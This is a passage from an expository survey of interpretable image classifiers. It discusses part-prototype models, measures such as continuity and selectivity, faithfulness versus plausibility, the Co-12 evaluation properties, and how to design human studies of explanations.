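Another problem is that several prototypes of a class often end up representing the same thing. If all ten prototypes of a species match its head, the ten pictures in the explanation all give the same reason. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this prototype collapse in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*. They trace it to late training, when a network tends to move all the latent vectors of a class towards their average because this makes the classes easier to separate. The prototypes of the class then move to the same point. Earlier models added a penalty for similar prototypes, but Jia and colleagues argue that the training objective of classifying correctly can outweigh it.

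Their model requires the prototype vectors of a class to be perpendicular to one another, and the training procedure restores this condition after every step. With vectors of two numbers, (1, 0) and (0, 1) would be allowed, but (1, 0) and (0.99, 0.14) would not. On the bird photographs, the model compares with ProtoPNet as follows:

| | ProtoPNet | Jia and colleagues' model | The same without the perpendicular requirement |
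|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.0% | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Consistency | 56.0 | 76.8 | 65.0 |
| Stability | 42.0 | 49.2 | 44.2 |

The last column suggests that a good part of the improvement comes from the requirement itself. The best ordinary classifier in the comparison reached 89.2 percent, so interpretable classifiers no longer have to be much less accurate on this task. Stability is still low, though, and rose by only about 7 points.

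Perpendicular vectors don't have to represent different parts. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) each represent one part, rotating them by 45 degrees gives two vectors that are still perpendicular but each mix both parts. Jia and colleagues therefore add penalties that favour small matching areas with little overlap. In their evaluation, 50 participants rated the explanations as more varied and more concise than ProtoPNet's, but the evaluation did not test whether participants could predict the model's answers.

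Part of the original argument for ProtoPNet also does not apply to this model. In ProtoPNet, each prototype equals the representation of the training patch displayed for it. This model's final prototypes are directions in latent space, and the displayed patch is only an illustration, chosen because it fits the direction best.

Two other papers address the same problem in different ways. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) forms prototypes by grouping the features of large pretrained vision models instead of learning free vectors. *Diverse by Design* (Lin, 2026) gives each prototype its own attention mechanism, which selects the part of the picture to use, and reports 81.69 percent accuracy on the birds. Both papers still describe redundant prototypes as a common fault of existing models.

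### Parts learned without class labels

*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) starts from DINOv2, a large vision model trained without labels, and leaves it unchanged. It learns a dictionary of 1,024 part concepts and assigns each position in a picture to one of them, using at most 16 concepts per picture. A separate code records what the part looks like, such as the type of wheel. A small network then reconstructs DINOv2's representation of the whole picture from the concepts, their positions and these codes. A linear classifier reached 83.2 percent accuracy on ImageNet using the reconstruction, compared with 83.4 percent using DINOv2's original representation.

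In one study, 120 participants saw a concept and tried to pick the matching region from four in a new picture. They were right 69 percent of the time with DisParQ, 60 percent with PIP-Net and 53 percent with CFM, a method that names its concepts in words. Guessing would give 25 percent. This is better evidence than a rating, since people had to apply what they had learned. It shows that they could tell where a concept would appear, but not that they could predict which class the model would choose.

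Removing the codes for appearance lowered the linear classifier's accuracy by 12.2 points, so much of the information lies in how a part looks and not just in which part it is. The study did not test whether people understood the codes.

In DisParQ, a further network combines the concepts before the model reaches its answer, so the answer is also not a sum of matches. To explain a prediction, Pardyl and colleagues remove one concept at a time and measure how much the class score falls. This directly tests what the model depends on, like erasing the copyright tag from a photograph. But the measurement is made from outside the model, whereas ProtoPNet's scores are steps in its own calculation.

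### What the survey of 53 papers found

Elhadri and colleagues reviewed 53 papers on part-prototype models published in leading venues between 2019 and 2025. They conclude that these models have not become a competitive alternative to post-hoc explanation, mainly because of problems with the number and quality of their prototypes. Nobody knows how to choose the right number of prototypes. A small set is easier to read, but a larger set lets the model learn more meaningful prototypes.

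Most of the evidence comes from images, the subject of 42 of the 53 papers. Many of the standard tests involve telling apart species of birds or models of cars, which have parts with familiar names. It is less clear what a part should be in a text or in readings from a sensor. Even in photographs, a patch may be too large to interpret. In a model that estimates house prices from pictures of neighbourhoods, one patch can contain several features of a street, any of which might have affected the estimate.

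Medicine is an obvious use for such models, since doctors also compare new cases with known ones. PIP-Net has learned prototypes for ankle fractures that match recognised types. But Elhadri and colleagues report that part-prototype models often fail to pick out the relevant region in medical images and learn many irrelevant prototypes. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, separates models that compare parts of a scan from those that compare whole patient cases. It also notes that a model can use prototypes in its decisions even if nobody can tell what a particular prototype means. A radiologist can judge better than most people whether two patches show the same abnormality, but could not see that both came from the same scanner.

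Researchers also lack an agreed way to evaluate these models. In their survey, Elhadri and colleagues found 45 papers that propose or apply methods but only three that mainly analyse existing ones. The number of papers rose until 2023 and then fell. They suggest that the field may have slowed because its open problems are difficult, but their search covered only papers in selected venues that cite ProtoPNet, so it may have missed newer work based on other models.

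## Criteria for judging an explanation

Purity, consistency and stability measure how reliably a part-prototype corresponds to one part of a bird, but they cannot be used to compare it with a heatmap or a generated image. Montavon and colleagues propose two broader criteria. Continuity requires nearly equal inputs to have nearly equal explanations, and selectivity requires an explanation to identify the features that affect the output most. Both apply to explanations in the narrow sense, in which each feature xᵢ of an input x receives a relevance score Rᵢ(x).

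### Continuity

The measure of continuity is the largest value, over all pairs of different inputs x and x′, of

‖R(x) − R(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖₂

The numerator is the sum of the absolute changes in the scores, and the denominator is the Euclidean distance between the inputs. Lower values are better.

Take the function f(x) = max(x₁, x₂), which returns the larger of two positive numbers. A simple way to score a feature is to square the rate at which the output changes with it. If x₁ is larger, a small change in x₂ has no effect, so the scores are 1 and 0. If x₂ is larger, they are 0 and 1. The table compares these gradient scores with those from layer-wise relevance propagation, applied to a small network that computes the same function:

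| Input | Output | Gradient scores | Relevance propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.01, 1) | 1.01 | (1, 0) | (0.51, 0.50) |
| (1, 1.01) | 1.01 | (0, 1) | (0.50, 0.51) |

The inputs are 0.014 apart, but the gradient scores change by 2 in total, a ratio of about 141. This ratio grows without limit as the inputs approach the line x₁ = x₂. The scores from relevance propagation change by 0.02, a ratio of 1.4.

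An explanation with a low ratio is not necessarily good. A method that always gave both features a score of 0.5 would have the best possible ratio, zero, but people would learn nothing from it. The jump in the gradient scores correctly reflects the function, which stops depending on one input and starts depending on the other. Someone who wants to know which input to change needs to see that. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) adds that researchers should check that the model's output stays the same for both inputs before they compare the explanations.

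### Selectivity

To measure selectivity, a program records the model's output, removes the feature with the highest relevance score, records the output again, and repeats this until no features are left. If the explanation has found the right features, the output drops quickly and the area under the curve of recorded values is small. For images, researchers call this procedure pixel-flipping.

Suppose f = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, the input is (1, 1, 1), and removing a feature means setting it to zero. The average of the recorded outputs can stand in for the area:

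| Order of removal | Recorded outputs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ (correct ranking) | 6, 3, 1 | 3.33 |
| x₃, x₂, x₁ (reverse ranking) | 6, 5, 3 | 4.67 |

Scores of 100, 2 and 1 would do as well as 3, 2 and 1 on this test, because it checks only their order. Nauta and colleagues describe a stricter test that removes one feature at a time and checks whether the output falls in proportion to the feature's score. In this example the output falls by 3, 2 and 1, so the stricter test would show that the score of 100 is far too high.

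The result also depends on how the program removes a feature. Suppose it replaces each feature with its average in the data, and the averages are 1, 0 and 0. Replacing x₁ then changes nothing, so the ranking that was correct before records 6, 6 and 4. The reverse ranking still records 6, 5 and 3, so it now scores better. Setting x₁ to zero measures how much of the output comes from x₁, while using the average measures how much comes from x₁ differing from its average.

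When part of a photograph is covered, the colour of the cover can itself change the output a great deal, as in Sokol and Flach's experiment. Montavon and colleagues recommend keeping the altered image as close to real data as possible. According to Nauta and colleagues, some researchers retrain the model without the removed features, but they are then testing a different model. Others fill the gap with generated content. With any of these methods, comparing the curve with one produced by removing features in random order is a useful precaution.

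### Applying the two criteria to prototypes

Neither formula applies directly to a class prototype, which has no relevance scores and does not explain one particular input. But one can still check whether a small change in the model or the data leads to a very different prototype. In the earlier example, a class has one group of members around 2 and another around −6. If the first group's share of the members falls from 51 to 49 percent, the most likely member, which serves as the prototype, jumps from about 2 to about −6 although the class has hardly changed. Showing a prototype for each group avoids this jump.

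To meet the selectivity criterion, a prototype has to support a claim about which features raise the class score. If the bill and streaked breast seem to matter in a prototype of a sparrow, covering them in real photographs should lower the sparrow score more than covering other areas of the same size. A generated or selected prototype includes no ranking of its features, so a person has to decide what to cover, and the test partly measures that person's interpretation of the prototype.

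Part-prototypes are easier to test because each has a similarity score and a location. However, Nauta and Seifert (2023) point out in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* that a part can occur more than once in an image. A network can still detect a car-tyre prototype when one of four tyres is hidden, so the test should hide every patch that matches the prototype well. They also describe the reverse test, which starts from a random image, adds the pixels most relevant to a prototype, and measures how quickly the similarity rises.

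### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning) from its plausibility (how convincing people find it). They warn that researchers often confuse the two. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge relies on it to understand why a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend.

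Asking people whether they approve of an explanation measures its plausibility. They cannot judge its faithfulness because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. People can even prefer an unfaithful explanation. For example, a faithful explanation of the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag would point to the tag. A viewer might dismiss this as a malfunction and prefer a picture of a horse.

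An explanation that helps people perform better is not necessarily faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they would trust the right answers more often and make better decisions. Yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

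*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats pursuing plausibility as an ethical issue because a plausible explanation can persuade people whether or not the model is correct.

Some tests of faithfulness do not depend on whether people approve of the explanation. One is to replace the model's weights with random numbers and produce the explanation again. If the explanation stays the same, it does not depend on what the model learned. Nauta and colleagues stress that passing this test is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Another test is to build a data set in which the researchers know which feature the model must use. Nauta and Seifert mention an experiment in which researchers added a yellow square to images to see whether the prototypes would reveal it. Such tests assume that the model learned to use the planted feature, which high accuracy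 supports but does not prove.

Jacovi and Goldberg want models with built-in explanations to face the same tests as post-hoc methods. Nauta and Seifert agree, though they consider the reasoning of part-prototype models correct by design except for the step that turns a vector into a picture. In ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, 35 percent of the prototypes did not overlap with the bird when their patches were displayed in the original way. Only 0.5 percent missed the bird with a method that traces each similarity score back to the pixels. Someone who trusted the original pictures might have concluded that about a third of the prototypes represented background.

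Because any simplified account loses information, Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring how faithful an explanation is for particular models, tasks or groups of inputs. An explanation of the sparrow class could then be faithful enough for perched birds even if it were unreliable for birds in flight.

### Three levels of evaluation

A faithful explanation may still be useless to the people who receive it. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation, which differ in whether people take part and how realistic their task is:

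| Level | What happens | Example for a pneumonia classifier | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts do the real task | Radiologists diagnose patients with the help of explanations | Researchers have a specific use in mind |
| Human-grounded | People, often without expertise, do a simplified task | Volunteers predict the classifier's answers | The question is general, or experts are hard to recruit |
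| Functionally-grounded | A program calculates a measure without participants | The program covers parts of X-rays and records the output | Studies with people have validated the measure, the method is still immature, or a human study would be unethical |

At the first level, they recommend comparing the explanations with ones written by people, to show how much a good explanation could help. Few studies reach this level. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers from leading conferences between 2014 and 2020 that introduced an explanation method. A third offered only selected examples as evidence. Another 22 percent included a study with people, and 23 percent of those studies, or about one paper in twenty overall, used experts in the field.

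Tests without people are much cheaper, but they are a poor substitute if their scores do not track what people understand. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this link with 200 participants, who learned to predict how a simulated AI would classify graphs of values over time. A highlight showed which part of each graph the AI had supposedly used. It overlapped with the part actually used by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent, depending on the participant's group. Participants had 20 practice trials with feedback and then 20 test trials without it.

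People predicted less accurately when the highlights were 70 or 55 percent faithful than when they were 100 percent faithful, but no worse at 55 than at 70. The comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlights, only some participants did much better than chance. A large gain in faithfulness can therefore help people, but a small gain may not. The graphs were artificial, so participants could not use the visual knowledge that people bring to photographs of birds, and the results may not carry over to prototypes.

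### Forward simulation and its controls

The task in this experiment was forward simulation, which needs careful controls because people can predict well for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

Suppose a bird classifier correctly identifies the species in 90 percent of photographs. A birdwatcher who ignores the explanations and names the true species will predict 90 percent of its answers. If the researchers choose photographs so that the classifier gets half of them wrong, the same strategy scores only 50 percent. A fair test of explanations therefore includes enough of the classifier's mistakes to separate knowledge of birds from knowledge of the classifier.

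A test of whether explanations help people predict a model's behavior needs a comparison without explanations, either in a second group or with the same people beforehand. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) compares the same people's predictions in two phases, before and after explanations are available. For prototypes, a group that sees randomly chosen images is also useful, because any set of examples may teach people something about the data.

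The explanation must not reveal the answer. If participants see a finch prototype whenever the classifier chooses "finch", they can copy the answer without understanding anything. Researchers can avoid this by showing prototypes only during practice, or by showing prototypes of every class with each test photograph. The test photographs should also include ordinary cases, because people in earlier experiments did much worse when the photographs were less extreme.

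In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed experiments to isolate the effect of five kinds of explanation for text and tables. They found clear benefits in very few cases. One was their prototype method in counterfactual simulation. In this task, people see an input, its explanation and the model's output, and then predict the output for an altered input. The task suits prototypes because people can infer different rules from the same example. If someone has seen only a red ball, asking about a green one helps reveal which rule they inferred. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much they helped. Baer and colleagues found that ratings were related to accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct.

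Some researchers save time by replacing human participants with another model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one model with explanations and another without them, on the same examples, and compares their predictions. This comparison is needed because *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that language models in this role can make predictions without using the explanations.

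People can predict a model's behavior accurately without knowing the basis for its outputs. Some participants in Baer and colleagues' study predicted the AI's behavior accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it used. Asking people to state the rule as well as apply it helps detect this.

### Twelve properties of an explanation

Nauta and colleagues combined criteria from the literature into twelve properties, called Co-12 because each name begins with "co". They group them by whether they mainly concern an explanation's content, its presentation or its user. The examples in the last column apply them to prototypes of a sparrow:

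| Group | Property | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | The explanation is true to the model | The classifier really does respond to the streaks in the picture |
| Content | Completeness | It covers enough of the model's behaviour | The prototypes include sparrows in flight |
| Content | Consistency | Identical inputs have identical explanations | Explaining the same photograph twice gives the same prototypes |
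| Content | Continuity | Similar inputs have similar explanations | Faint noise does not change which prototypes match |
| Content | Contrastivity | It shows why the model did not give another answer | The picture differs from the finch prototype in ways that affect the decision |
| Content | Covariate complexity | People can understand the features it uses | A patch stands for a bill, not a mixture of bill and twig |
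| Presentation | Compactness | It is short | The viewer sees five pictures instead of 500 |
| Presentation | Composition | Its format is clear | Each patch appears with the whole bird around it |
| Presentation | Confidence | It includes reliable information about certainty | A match comes with an estimate of how reliable it is |
| User | Context | It suits the user's needs and expertise | A birdwatcher and a programmer receive different details |
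| User | Coherence | It agrees with what people already know | An expert recognises the bird as a sparrow |
| User | Controllability | The user can adjust or correct it | The user can switch off a prototype that shows a twig |

Correctness is another name for faithfulness, and coherence corresponds to plausibility. Listing them separately reduces the risk of presenting one as the other. Of the papers in the review that measured any properties, most covered only one or two, and those that covered just one often covered coherence.

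The scheme remains in use. Schlinge and colleagues built on Nauta and Seifert's version when they wrote software with 22 measures for part-prototype models. *EXCODER* (2026) uses several of the properties to judge explanations of data that change over time.

The twelve properties cannot be combined into a single score without first deciding how much each one matters. A high score on a property is not always desirable. The horse classifier relies on a copyright tag, which people would not expect to identify a horse, so a correct explanation of it should have low coherence.

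### Judging explanations by the decisions they enable

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) argues that the field should judge its work by what people can do with it. The paper calls research actionable if its findings guide decisions that people would not otherwise have made and that serve a goal outside interpretability, such as making a model safer.

They measure this on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely the research specifies an action, and validation is how well the evidence shows that the action works. A paper on the horse classifier would score low on both if it only suggested that its method might improve data sets. It would score high on both if it identified the tagged photographs, removed the tags, retrained the classifier and showed that pasting a tag onto a picture without a horse no longer made the classifier label it as a horse.

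Orgad and colleagues also want researchers to compare interpretability methods with ordinary alternatives. They cite a benchmark in which changing a language model's instructions or training it further often controlled it better than interpretability methods. A new method that beats only other interpretability methods might still be a poor choice for someone who needs to control a model.

In one competition that bears directly on generated prototypes, people used generated images to look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a classifier to cause particular mistakes. They detected 49 percent of the backdoors, significantly more than with methods that highlight features in existing data. This is stronger evidence of usefulness than a rating of how realistic the images look. However, people still missed just over half the backdoors, and planted faults may be easier or harder to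 find than accidental ones.

David Bau objects that researchers cannot yet know which techniques will prove useful, so the field also needs work driven by curiosity. Orgad and colleagues agree and say they do not expect every project to lead to immediate action. Others argue that only safety should count as a goal, partly because insights from interpretability could also make models more powerful. Orgad and colleagues prefer a broader standard that includes performance. They also concede that many lines of research still lack decisive evidence that interpretability beats the alternatives.

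A useful explanation can also be unfaithful. The system that highlighted random punctuation would improve people's decisions, so it would pass a test of usefulness alone. Orgad and colleagues partly guard against this by also testing whether changing the components that an explanation identifies has the predicted effect. Reassurance may also count for too little under their definition. If an audit finds no fault and a hospital goes ahead with a classifier as planned, the audit has changed no decision, even though a different result would have.

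### When criteria conflict

An explanation with few prototypes is easier to read, but it may omit much of the class. Judging an explanation by its number of prototypes can also favor a worse design. Nauta and Seifert describe a classifier that detects whether a picture contains a sun or a dog. It could use a single prototype that responds to both, but two separate prototypes would be easier to understand. The right number to show depends partly on how much time the reader has. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast bedside decisions, which people must make quickly, with scientific work, where they may spend hours on an explanation. A doctor may need the two or three most relevant prototypes, while an inspector looking for rare failures needs wide coverage.

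Natural-looking prototypes can hide a classifier's faults, as the misplaced class boundary showed. Someone checking a classifier should therefore accept less natural-looking prototypes than someone who only wants to learn about the class.

The conflict between readability and faithfulness is harder to settle. Zhang and colleagues rank examples below heatmaps, descriptions of internal units and logical rules in explanatory power. An example is easy to look at, but the viewer has to work out the explanation from it. A caption such as "streaked breast" makes a prototype easier to read but adds a claim that could be false. If a court or a rejected loan applicant will rely on the explanation, faithfulness has to come first. It is then better to simplify the explanation by stating which cases it covers than by giving a neater but inaccurate reason. In a lesson about birds, a teacher can choose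 the clearest picture because the pupils aren't studying the classifier.

The following table applies the main criteria to the three kinds of prototype:

| Criterion | Generated | Selected from data | Built into the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | Varies with the method | Usually good, since the examples are real | Patches are usually recognisable, but their common feature may be unclear |
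| Faithfulness | Usually depends on the model's responses, but a strong image generator can hide faults | Weak if the selection ignores the model | The final sum is part of the computation, but the vectors and displayed patches need testing |
| Plausibility | Can be high because of the generator alone | Can be high whatever the model has learned | Can be high even if the vectors match for hidden reasons |
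| Continuity | Repeat the search with different starting points and slightly changed models | Repeat the selection with slightly different samples | Add faint noise or compression to the photograph |
| Selectivity | Add or remove the suspected feature in real photographs | Add or remove the suspected feature in real photographs | Cover all matching patches and measure the class score |
| Coverage | Run several searches or draw many samples | Add prototypes and criticisms | Add prototypes, at the cost of a longer explanation |
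| Forward simulation | Compare with real images | Compare with randomly chosen images | Hide class labels and scores that reveal the answer |
| Actionability | Can suggest faults to test in real photographs | Can supply typical and unusual cases for testing | Can let users remove a faulty prototype |
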